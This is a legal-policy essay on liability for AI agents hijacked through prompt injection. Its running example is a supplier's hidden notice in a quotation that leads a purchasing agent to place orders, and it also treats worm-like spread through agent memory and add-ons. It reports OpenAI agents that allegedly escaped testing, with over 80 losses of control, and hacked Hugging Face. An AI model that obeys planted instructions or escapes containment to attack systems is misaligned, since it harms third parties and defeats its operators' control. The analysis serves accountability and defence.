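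Many other courts refused to follow. The California Supreme Court held in Richards v. Stanley (1954) that the owner of an ordinary car with the key left in it owed nothing to the people a thief injured. Ten years later, in Hergenrether v. East, it held the owner of a two-ton truck liable. The truck had stood overnight, partly loaded and with its key inside, in a district where theft was likely, and a heavy truck can do great damage in unskilled hands. English judges have been stricter with victims. In Topp v London Country Bus (1993), a bus company left a minibus at a stop with its key in, a thief killed a cyclist with it, and the company was not liable.

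These cases reflect a rule about intervening crime. Courts traditionally treated a third party's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) makes an exception when the likelihood of such a crime is one of the things that made the defendant's conduct careless. This exception fits A rather well, because the main reason not to let an agent spend $300,000 unsupervised after reading strangers' mail is that a stranger might tell it what to buy. Hergenrether also helps C, because it ties the owner's duty to how dangerous the machine is in the wrong hands. An agent that can only draft emails is less dangerous, and so more like the ordinary car.

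C's other obstacle is harder to overcome. Courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. In the classic American case, Robins Dry Dock v. Flint (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship could not recover what it lost while the ship was out of use. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the same principle to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Judges worry that liability would otherwise have no limit, since one accident can cost thousands of people money. The rule was no obstacle in Ross, where the stolen truck ran someone over, but it is one for a website that loses a day's sales, as the typical victim of the 2000 attacks did.

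C's $900,000 loss is also purely financial. C bought the steel willingly and cut it itself, and no one else damaged anything it owned. The rule on financial loss has an exception for some people who reasonably rely on a careless statement made to them in the course of business. Moffatt recovered the difference between the fare he had paid and the bereavement fare on that basis, and C could argue that an order is the same kind of statement. A competitor that loses sales because A's hijacked agent has bought up all the steel could not make that argument. The contract route matters so much to C because, if the orders bind A, C can claim what A promised to pay and the rule on financial loss doesn't apply.

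German courts addressed the question through copyright law. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a song that someone had shared over a private Wi-Fi network while its owner was on holiday. The owner had never changed the router's factory password. The court held that the owner could be ordered to prevent further infringements and had to cover the cost of the warning letter, but owed no damages for the song. In 2016 the European Court of Justice reached a similar result for a shop with open Wi-Fi. The shop owed the record company no damages, but a national court could order it to put a password on the network. Germany's parliament abolished most such orders against Wi-Fi providers in 2017, though rights holders could still ask for particular content to be blocked. An order to fix a security weakness would give C nothing, though it might help A's forty suppliers.

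No court appears to have made someone whose computer was infected without their knowledge pay damages to a stranger it attacked. This doesn't mean that courts have rejected such claims, because few victims had reason to bring one. A large botnet attack uses thousands of machines, each adding a little traffic, and their owners are scattered, hard to identify and mostly unable to pay much. The loss is also usually financial rather than physical. The duty that Henderson and Yarbrough proposed twenty-five years ago is still largely untested.

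### What a firm can do that a household could not

Several of those practical reasons don't apply to agents. C doesn't have to find thousands of owners, because one agent caused the entire loss and its owner's name is on the orders. A is also a business with assets and probably some insurance.

Firm A differs from a household with an infected computer in more than its ability to pay. The household bought a general-purpose machine and never decided to give it the power to attack websites, and the infection ran unseen on software the family had no means of inspecting. Firm A gave its agent a specific power over other people's money and can withdraw it. The firm can also record what the agent reads and does. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need such logs anyway to satisfy the FTC, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Venable warns that the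 same logs can later be used as evidence against the firm.

But a firm that can log its agent can't necessarily spot a hijack, since the orders to C would look ordinary in A's records. The owners of *AgentWorm*'s "asymptomatic carriers" would have had even less reason to look. OpenAI, which has far more expertise than a maker of packaging machines, failed to notice what hundreds of its own agents were doing to Hugging Face. A court that blamed A for missing the notice would be expecting a lot. Blaming A for the $300,000 limit is much fairer, because a lower limit reduces the damage whether or not anybody detects the hijack.

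The stolen-car cases support the same conclusion. A driver loses nothing by taking the key out of the ignition. A can't stop its agent from reading suppliers' documents, because reading them is the agent's job. But A can require a human signature before a document leads to an irrevocable order, which is the closest it can come to taking out the key.

Not every deploying firm resembles A, either. A plumber who runs OpenClaw on a laptop with default settings is legally a business, but knows about as much about what the software is doing as a household with an infected computer. The setting that stopped the infection in *AgentWorm* is off by default. Unlike the household, the plumber chose to connect the agent to a bank account, but that difference is smaller than the one between the household and A.

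### The reply that the firm is a victim too

A's best defence is that it was the victim of a crime. B's employee planted a notice, took over A's agent and used A's name to ruin an order book. A has lost the use of the agent, has to clean up after the attack and may lose suppliers who no longer trust its messages. Making A pay C as well seems to punish it for what a criminal did with its property.

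This is partly right. If A took every precaution that a reasonable firm would take, C can't recover in negligence and would need contract law or a stricter rule of liability. But A can be a victim and still have been careless. The owner in Ross was liable even though its truck had been stolen. C is also a victim, and had less to do with the crime than A did. In Lickbarrow v Mason (1787), English judges stated a general principle that when one of two innocent people must bear the loss from a third party's wrong, it should be the one who made the wrong possible. Later judges found this much too broad, since almost anyone who owns something worth stealing could be said to have made a crime possible. The principle is more convincing when the innocent party made the crime possible for its own profit and could have limited the damage cheaply.

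A practical version of A's reply is harder to answer. A firm that expects to be charged $900,000 if it admits to a hijack has a reason to keep quiet or avoid investigating. A's forty suppliers need to hear about the notice quickly, and only A knows who they are. Charging A might therefore make firms less candid about hijacks, even as it makes them more careful to prevent them. It is unknown how much candor would be lost, but lowering A's liability if it warned others promptly would reduce the loss.

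The reply also holds only if there was a crime. If B's engineers left a test notice among the agent's files by mistake, nobody attacked A, and the rule on intervening crime would not apply. A would then have an ordinary complaint that its supplier, B, was careless. A needs B's records to establish whether there was an attack or a mistake.

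## The case for charging the firm whose agent did the hijacking

A's agent would never have written to C without B's quotation. On this view, B should bear the loss because it began with B, and charging A punishes a firm that an outsider used. The California Attorney General's Office applies the same principle to the attack on Hugging Face in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, arguing that the public should not have to pay for its own protection against AI companies' "unsafe experiments". A could make much the same argument against B.

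Charging B also makes practical sense because B can check its files more easily than A can. B knows what its quotations should contain, so it can compare each outgoing file with its price list and hold back anything that doesn't match. A receives files from dozens of suppliers and can't know what each meant to send. Fixing the problem at B also protects all of B's customers. If only A ever pays, B has little reason to check what its agent sends.

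How far the law supports this view depends on which of the three versions is true.

### If B planted the notice

Deliberately planting false orders is hacking in the ordinary sense, and it is also fraud. B arranged for the orders to reach C and meant C to act on them, so C could sue B for deceit. The rule against recovering purely financial loss limits claims for carelessness, so it wouldn't protect B. C would still have to find out that B was behind the orders.

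It is less obvious that B broke the laws against hacking, because B never logged in to anything. The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, sets out the Act's main offences. These include intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly transmitting code in order to cause damage. The last fits the notice best, because it covers sending "information" or a "command" as well as a program, and it doesn't require the sender to have accessed anything. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, which could well describe what the notice does to the agent's stored notes.

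The access offences are harder to apply. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation as a yes-or-no question of whether a person may access a system. A police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. B would argue that A's inbox was open to any supplier. A would reply that its ordering system was closed to B, and that B got in by steering an agent that had a login.

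An older case helps A. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers. It spread partly through a flaw in an email program that anyone could send messages to. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, partly because he had not used the email program in any way related to its intended function. A's agent is meant to read quotations, so a supplier that gives it purchasing instructions in hidden text is likewise not using it for its intended function.

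California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, is broader. It defines access to include instructing a computer or communicating with its logical or memory resources, which fits prompt injection fairly well. It punishes anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. The firms would again dispute how far A's invitation to send quotations gave B permission, but "causes to be accessed" helps A, because A's own agent logged in. Section 502 also prohibits introducing a "computer contaminant", meaning instructions designed to alter or transmit information without its owner's permission, including those that "usurp the normal operation of the computer". The legislature had viruses in mind. B would argue that a paragraph of English is not a set of computer instructions, and courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's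 favour.

No court appears to have decided whether sending text that another firm's agent obeys counts as unauthorised access. In a related case in 2025, the medical search company OpenEvidence sued a rival under the federal Act, alleging that the rival had used prompt injection to extract its chatbot's confidential instructions. That dispute was about a person questioning a chatbot, with no second firm's agent involved.

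Even a clear ruling might not help C much. Under section 502, only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue. The federal Act lets any person who suffers damage or loss sue, but it defines loss mainly as the cost of responding to an intrusion and of interrupted service, and C's wasted steel is neither. C would do better to sue for fraud, though these statutes could help A recover the cost of cleaning its agent.

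### If nobody at B knew

In the other two versions, B has no such intent. Its agent either merged a test notice into the quotation by mistake or copied the notice from an earlier sender. C then has no fraud claim, and the hacking statutes become much harder to use.

California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the person knows the act is illegal. B's staff would not need to have heard of prompt injection, but somebody would have to know that B was getting into A's systems. The engineers who wrote the test notice knew it existed but did not know it had gone out. In the infected version, they had never seen the notice.

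Cohen and colleagues see a possible way round this in a federal offence that involves recklessness. They argue that a company might be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and tests the model on hacking tasks with some connection to the internet. But the offence requires recklessness only about the damage, and the access must be intentional. In both precedents they cite, the defendant meant to send the software that caused the damage, whereas B meant to send only prices and delivery dates. Morris meant to release his program, though he didn't intend the damage. In Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a software update that Porsche had meant to send but that had unintentionally damaged a car.

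An agent's reasoning may show something like intent, but it is uncertain whether that intent counts as the firm's. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, as saying that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Tucker also reports that FBI director Kash Patel wants to pursue people who build models to commit crimes. Neither B's engineers nor OpenAI's would fit that description.

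A warning could change B's position. If A tells B that its quotations contain hidden orders, and B lets its agent keep sending them, B can no longer say that it didn't know. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a start-up had entered Facebook's systems with users' consent, and the appeals court held that it broke the federal Act only once it carried on after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. B can't protect itself by refusing to look either, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Someone is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

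Before any warning, A's claim would be for negligence, and cases about infectious disease offer a rough guide. In John B. v. Superior Court (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a person with reason to know of an HIV infection could be liable for passing it to a partner. In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), the same court declined to hold an employer liable after a worker allegedly caught COVID-19 on the job and infected his wife. The harm was foreseeable, but the court feared the number of claims that would follow if employers owed a duty to every worker's household. A is more like the partner because it received the notice straight from B, while the customers of A's forty suppliers are more like the worker's wife.

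### Reservoirs, tigers and dogs

To prove negligence, A and C need to know what happened inside B, and B holds the records. Under strict liability they wouldn't need to know this, because B would pay however careful it had been. The classic case is Rylands v Fletcher (1868). Rylands had a reservoir built for his mill, and the water burst through disused shafts into Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the English courts held him liable. One judge wrote that someone who brings a thing likely to do mischief onto his land must "keep it in at his peril".

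Jack Nelson, the deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a company whose agent escapes might resemble the owner of a tiger who "didn't put a lock on the cage". That is a negligence argument, since it blames the owner for the missing lock. Under the usual rule for tigers, which is stricter, the owner pays for the injuries the animal causes even if the cage was well locked.

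The comparison with a tiger fits B's sales agent poorly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) reserves strict liability for activities that meet two conditions: they create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and they are not in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. No amount of care makes an agent immune to prompt injection, but an agent that sends out price lists rarely endangers anybody physically. Such agents will also become more common as more firms adopt them, which makes the second condition harder to meet even though the total harm they do may grow. OpenAI's tests, which ran hundreds of agents on hacking tasks with the safeguards off, were rarer and far more dangerous, but it would still be hard to show that they met the requirement of physical harm.

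The rule for dogs fits better. An owner is usually strictly liable for a dog only after learning that it is unusually dangerous, although many American states have made owners liable for a first bite too. Under the traditional rule, B would be strictly liable only for corrupted quotations that its agent sent after a customer had complained.

Rylands also has an exception for the acts of strangers. In Rickards v Lothian (1913), somebody had blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, apparently out of malice. The person in charge of the building did not have to pay for the flood below. If B's agent had been infected, B would likewise argue that a stranger had caused the harm. The rule would then cover malfunctions but not infections, and the parties would again have to argue about which had happened. B would at least have to open its records to prove an infection, which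 is an improvement for A and C.

The English case of Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute (1966) is the closest to C's problem. A virus had allegedly escaped from a laboratory and infected cattle nearby. The authorities closed the local markets, and a firm of cattle auctioneers sued for its lost business. The judge held that the institute owed a duty to owners of cattle, but not to the auctioneers, who owned nothing that the virus could infect. He also rejected their claim under Rylands. Like the auctioneers, C only lost money, whereas A owns something that B's notice infected.

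### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Two lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face could soon test some of these arguments. In both, the plaintiff seeks to hold a firm responsible for what its own agents did to somebody else's systems. But no one alleges that OpenAI's agents hijacked another firm's agent.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing access to them, taking data, and introducing a computer contaminant. LASST does not own those computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a breach of another statute as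 an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs can't obtain damages under that law. LASST is seeking attorneys' fees and an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents.

Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. That may be enough, because in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) the state's supreme court counted staff time as such a loss when a doctors' association had spent it responding to an insurer's policy, so long as that work was separate from the lawsuit.

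The "knowingly" requirement is harder to prove. LASST argues that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to its complaint, the agents first escaped to the internet on 26 May and took over the package server on 26 June, both before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. If LASST can prove that staff understood what those events meant, it has a serious argument for wilful blindness. LASST also cites AB 316's bar on blaming the AI, but LASST must still prove knowledge. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

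Hugging Face has the most obvious claim for damages but is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says this is why the group went ahead. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. A victim that does business with the source may prefer a deal to a lawsuit, as A might with a supplier whose bearings it needs.

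California filed its own suit on 16 November, after an investigation that it accuses OpenAI of obstructing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so it may be able to win without proving that OpenAI knowingly broke into anything.

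Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) lists the remedies the state wants: an injunction, the surrender of profits, abatement of the nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, and their size depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If each of the agents' 17,600 actions against Hugging Face were one, each would owe $44 million.

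Other states had begun to act earlier. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, told it to preserve its records, and demanded that it stop tests prompting its models to pursue advanced attacks. Three weeks later Alabama, one of the signatories, issued a subpoena, and it is investigating possible breaches of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida, which also signed, had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability among the claims, but the suit predates the attack on Hugging Face and concerns a consumer product.

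Press reports up to late November mention no ruling in either Hugging Face suit. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026) describes California's suit only as filed.

### What would carry over to a hijack

A ruling for LASST on "causes to be accessed" would help A against B if B planted the notice or ignored a warning. It would help less if B suspected nothing. OpenAI had chosen models that were good at hacking, set them hacking tasks and removed their safeguards, whereas B had bought a sales agent to answer requests for prices. California's foreseeability argument is therefore weaker against B, though not hopeless, because there have been many public warnings about prompt injection. The claim about misleading statements would apply to B only if B had told its customers that it screened its agent's messages.

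A public nuisance claim may be more useful against a spreading infection than against a single false order. In California a public nuisance is a harmful condition or interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. C's $900,000 loss fell on one firm, but a notice saved in the memories of thousands of purchasing agents looks more like a nuisance, and a court could order whoever was responsible to pay for removing it. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay into a fund to clear lead paint from older homes, because they, or in one case a predecessor, had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger. Knowledge matters here too, so an unsuspecting B might escape liability. Other states are less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against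 Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them. B could make a similar argument, since it has no control over the notice once A's agent has saved it.

### When the source is missing, broke or infected

Charging the source requires finding it. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it. A firm that may have to pay for the damage has a reason to stay silent, whether it is the source or the deploying firm.

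Victims who find the source of an attack may still recover no money. The court that punished Morris fined him $10,050, although his program had disrupted computers across the country. In May 2000 a program called ILOVEYOU spread around the world by emailing itself to everyone in its victims' address books, much as A's agent sent the notice to its suppliers. Investigators traced it to a student in Manila, Onel de Guzman. Prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. Even if he had been held liable, he could have paid for only a small fraction of the damage. B is an operating business with money, so it is more likely to be able to pay than either man. But an attacker who expected a lawsuit could send the notice through a shell company with no assets, or from a country whose courts don't enforce American judgments.

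A deeper objection is that B may have been infected too. If B caught the notice from an earlier sender, it was once in A's position and has as strong a claim to be treated as a victim. A is also the source for its forty suppliers. A rule that charged every source regardless of fault would let A recover from B, but would also make A pay any supplier whose agent it had infected. B would seek payment from whoever had infected it, and so on back to the person who wrote the notice or, more probably, to the first firm that had kept no records. That firm would bear the loss because it couldn't show who had infected it, however careful it had been in other ways.

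Supporters can answer that this at least rewards firms for keeping records. They can also narrow the rule so that an infected source pays only if it ignored a warning or skipped checks that would have caught the notice. The narrower rule is sensible, but it charges B for being careless rather than for being the source, and A's $300,000 limit could then be judged by the same standard.

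## The case for charging the maker of the agent

A and B may both have been careful and still have bought agents that cannot reliably tell a stranger's text from their owner's instructions. People who want to charge the makers start from that shared weakness. Makers know about it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Makers can also do more about it than their customers can. A can make its own agent safer by lowering its spending limit, but a maker can improve every copy at once by training a better model or changing a default setting. A also has little chance of knowing which of two products a stranger could hijack more easily, because it could try a few hostile PDFs on each but has no access to the models' training.

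If makers pay for none of the harm, they gain little by selling a safer but less convenient agent. Senator Josh Hawley made the same case at a hearing on 30 September 2026. He called AI agents "a product" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026) and wanted whoever makes one recklessly to answer for the damage. Hawley was talking about agents that hack hospitals and banks, but his argument also applies fairly easily to hijacked ones.

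### The long argument over insecure software

Rustad and Koenig made a similar case for suing software vendors in 2005. *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime* argued that the industry had pushed the cost of making code safe onto its customers, and that vendors should pay when criminals got in through known vulnerabilities. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability, adds that it is unreasonable to leave users with the whole cost when one vulnerability can compromise untold numbers of computers, and this reasoning fits agents well. In a related article, Rustad and Koenig wanted some customers to pay too, namely firms that hold sensitive personal data and lose it to thieves through poor security.

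Courts did not take up the idea. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes American software developers as close to immune from claims outside contract. The main reason is the rule against recovering purely financial loss, which is also an obstacle for C in suing A for negligence. Courts have let cases proceed when faulty software caused a physical injury, such as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart or a fuel system stalled a truck in an intersection. But most software can't injure anyone physically. When it fails, it loses data, exposes secrets or stops a business from trading, and the rule covers all of these. Vendors also disclaim liability in their licences, and courts usually enforce the disclaimers.

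The rule is stricter in some states than in others. After a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal judge looked at the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not bar the claims at the outset in six of them. Still, C has a weaker case against the maker than against A. C can at least argue that A's orders are binding, but it never received anything from the maker.

Official bodies have tried to change this. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, recommended holding vendors liable for damage from known vulnerabilities they had left unpatched. The Biden administration called for legislation in 2023. Congress did not act on either proposal.

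Musser thinks such proposals are wrong to make liability depend on whether an attacker exploited a vulnerability. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers inserted the destructive program NotPetya into a Ukrainian company's accounting software. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that shut down computers around the world. Each caused losses of roughly $10 billion. Most reform proposals would expose the Ukrainian company to liability, though it could hardly have kept the hackers out, and spare CrowdStrike, which had cut corners, because only NotPetya involved an attacker. Likewise, the maker of A's agent might have to pay if B planted the notice, but not if B's agent had accidentally merged a test notice into the quotation, even though the weakness in A's agent and C's loss would be the same.

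Musser would instead treat software development as a profession. Developers would be liable for malpractice, much as doctors and lawyers are, but only to customers and others close to the contract. A would then have a claim against the maker, but C would not.

Warner and Sloan, in *Vulnerable Software*, accept that software has far too many vulnerabilities, but call liability for negligent or defective design an "unworkable" remedy. They would rely instead on social norms about how much risk a product may carry.

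### What the European directive covers

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. The victim has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

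Firm C gets nothing from it. The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings, and C is a company. Even a self-employed machinist in C's position would fail, because purely financial loss is not on the list of damage that counts. The list consists of:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
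- the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

A person could claim if a hijacked agent deleted their family photographs. The man Ash falsely accused could claim only if the accusation had made him ill, since damage to reputation is not on the list either. C may still sue under ordinary national law, which the directive leaves in place. Its prospects are better in France, where the law is fairly open to claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, than in Germany, where it mostly isn't.

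For the people it does protect, the directive is demanding. It counts software as a product, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, confirms that this includes AI systems and software used online without installation. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider cybersecurity requirements, foreseeable uses, and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. All three are relevant to a purchasing agent because its ordinary work is to read files from other firms' systems.

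The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts it.

A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. If B planted the notice, the maker of A's agent would still have to pay an injured person in full, and could then try to recover the money from B under national law. In the American cases on stolen cars, by contrast, the thief's crime often let the owner escape liability.

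Several companies may be liable for the same damage, such as one that sells the purchasing agent and another that supplies the model inside it. If both are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from either. The model's supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the agent built around the model. "Manufacturer" also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so if A had built its own agent, it would be both the deploying firm and the maker.

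### Free software

The directive exempts free and open-source software, which anyone may use and alter, but only if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that gives a program away as part of its business is still covered, and IAPP notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

The exemption matters because people can run agents on free programs such as OpenClaw, whose users can change any setting but often keep the defaults. Suppose volunteers with no business behind them publish such a program with a dangerous default, and a plumber installs it. If the plumber's agent injures someone, that person can't claim from the volunteers under the directive and would have to show that the plumber was negligent. A company that sells a product built on the same code is liable for defects in the volunteers' work as well as its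 own.

The exemption makes sense because volunteers earn no money from their work to pay for accidents, and many would stop publishing if they had to pay. But the exemption also makes charging makers least effective for some of the least expert users.

### Design, warnings and parts in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. A victim with only a financial loss would find such a claim harder to make, for the reasons Musser gives.

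The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the usual test for a design defect. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A similar test applies to missing warnings. If C could get past the rule on financial loss, it would argue that the agent should have asked a human before placing an order it could not cancel. The maker would reply that A had chosen to let the agent spend $300,000 without a signature.

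When a product contains parts from several companies, courts apply the component-parts doctrine. The supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in integrating it into the product and this made the product defective. Otherwise, the company that designed the finished product is liable. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected claims against DuPont, whose Teflon another company had used in jaw implants that broke apart in patients. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model could argue that it is in the same position as DuPont, because someone else decided to connect the model to an ordering system. That argument is weaker if a court considers the model's tendency to follow instructions in a document to be a defect in the model itself.

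The doctrine assumes that somebody picked the parts before the sale, but Anita Srinivasan points out in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that agents now pick them while they work. A's agent might pass a currency question to one company's agent and a shipping question to another's without any human having chosen that combination. A court would then have to decide whether the maker of A's agent had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified. Srinivasan suggests that legislators settle this in advance, for example by presuming that the maker of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

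European law has a partial answer. The directive makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective component if the manufacturer integrated it, or authorised or consented to its integration. A maker that lets its agent install add-ons from a public marketplace has arguably consented to whatever the agent picks. This could matter a good deal, since add-ons were the most effective route of infection in *AgentWorm*.

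A's agent, however, had read a quotation from B, a company on the other side of a sale. It had not delegated any of its work to B's agent, so the quotation was not a component. The component-parts doctrine therefore helps with hijacks that come through tools and add-ons, but a victim of one that arrives in ordinary business mail has to rely on the law of design and warnings.

### Bills in Congress

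The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Financial injury would count as harm, which would remove Firm C's main obstacle. But although the bill's main provisions are headed "harm to business or consumer", only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue. Firm C therefore could not bring a claim, just as in Europe.

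The bill also favours A. A court would have to dismiss the firm using the agent if the developer was in the case and able to pay, unless that firm had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. A change that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated is not a substantial modification. A's $300,000 limit was presumably a setting that the developer offered, so A would probably be dismissed, even though that limit is the easiest part of its conduct to criticise. As of late August, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, showed two more sponsors since March 2026 but no votes.

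Other proposals were newer or less complete:

- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies in a draft that would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. Whether California's AB 316 would survive would depend on the final wording.
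- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, with civil and criminal liability for developers and operators, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call gives the standard Hawley announced: reckless design for AI firms and reckless deployment for users.
- On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. C is a third party, so this draft is aimed most directly at its problem.

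Strict liability for makers would probably require a statute. At Hawley's hearing, Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that the maker was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring its product.

### Is every agent defective, or none?

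Even if nobody can build an agent that is immune to prompt injection, it doesn't follow that a maker's own agent isn't defective, though the maker can argue this because there is no immune design to compare it with. It also doesn't follow that all agents are defective and none should be on sale, as a victim can argue.

American law has already dealt with products that nobody knows how to make safe. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) uses the rabies vaccine of its day as an example. The vaccine could cause serious harm, but untreated rabies kills, so the vaccine was not considered defective if it was properly made and came with a proper warning. A purchasing agent is much less valuable than a rabies vaccine, but the same reasoning suggests that an unavoidable weakness doesn't by itself make a useful product defective.

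The European directive gives makers less room to avoid liability. It excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Prompt injection is well known, so the defence does not cover it, even if nobody can fix it. The Atlantic Council (2022) draws a similar line in arguing for negligence over strict liability. Because software will always have flaws, it says, the law should hold vendors accountable only for known risks. Makers would still be expected to address prompt injection under this more lenient approach.

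Makers can limit the damage after malicious text has hijacked the model. The same vulnerable model can run in a product that requires human approval before placing an irrevocable order, or in one that doesn't. A court can compare those two products without deciding whether anyone could build a perfect model. Whether an agent is defective would then depend on what it allows a hijacker to do.

One alternative design is to switch on OpenClaw's existing sealed container by default. The container stopped every attack in *AgentWorm*'s tests, but users would also lose changes they wanted to keep. It prevents planted instructions from surviving into later sessions, which might have protected A's forty suppliers. Only a check on the orders themselves would have protected C, because A's agent could have placed them in the same session in which it read the quotation.

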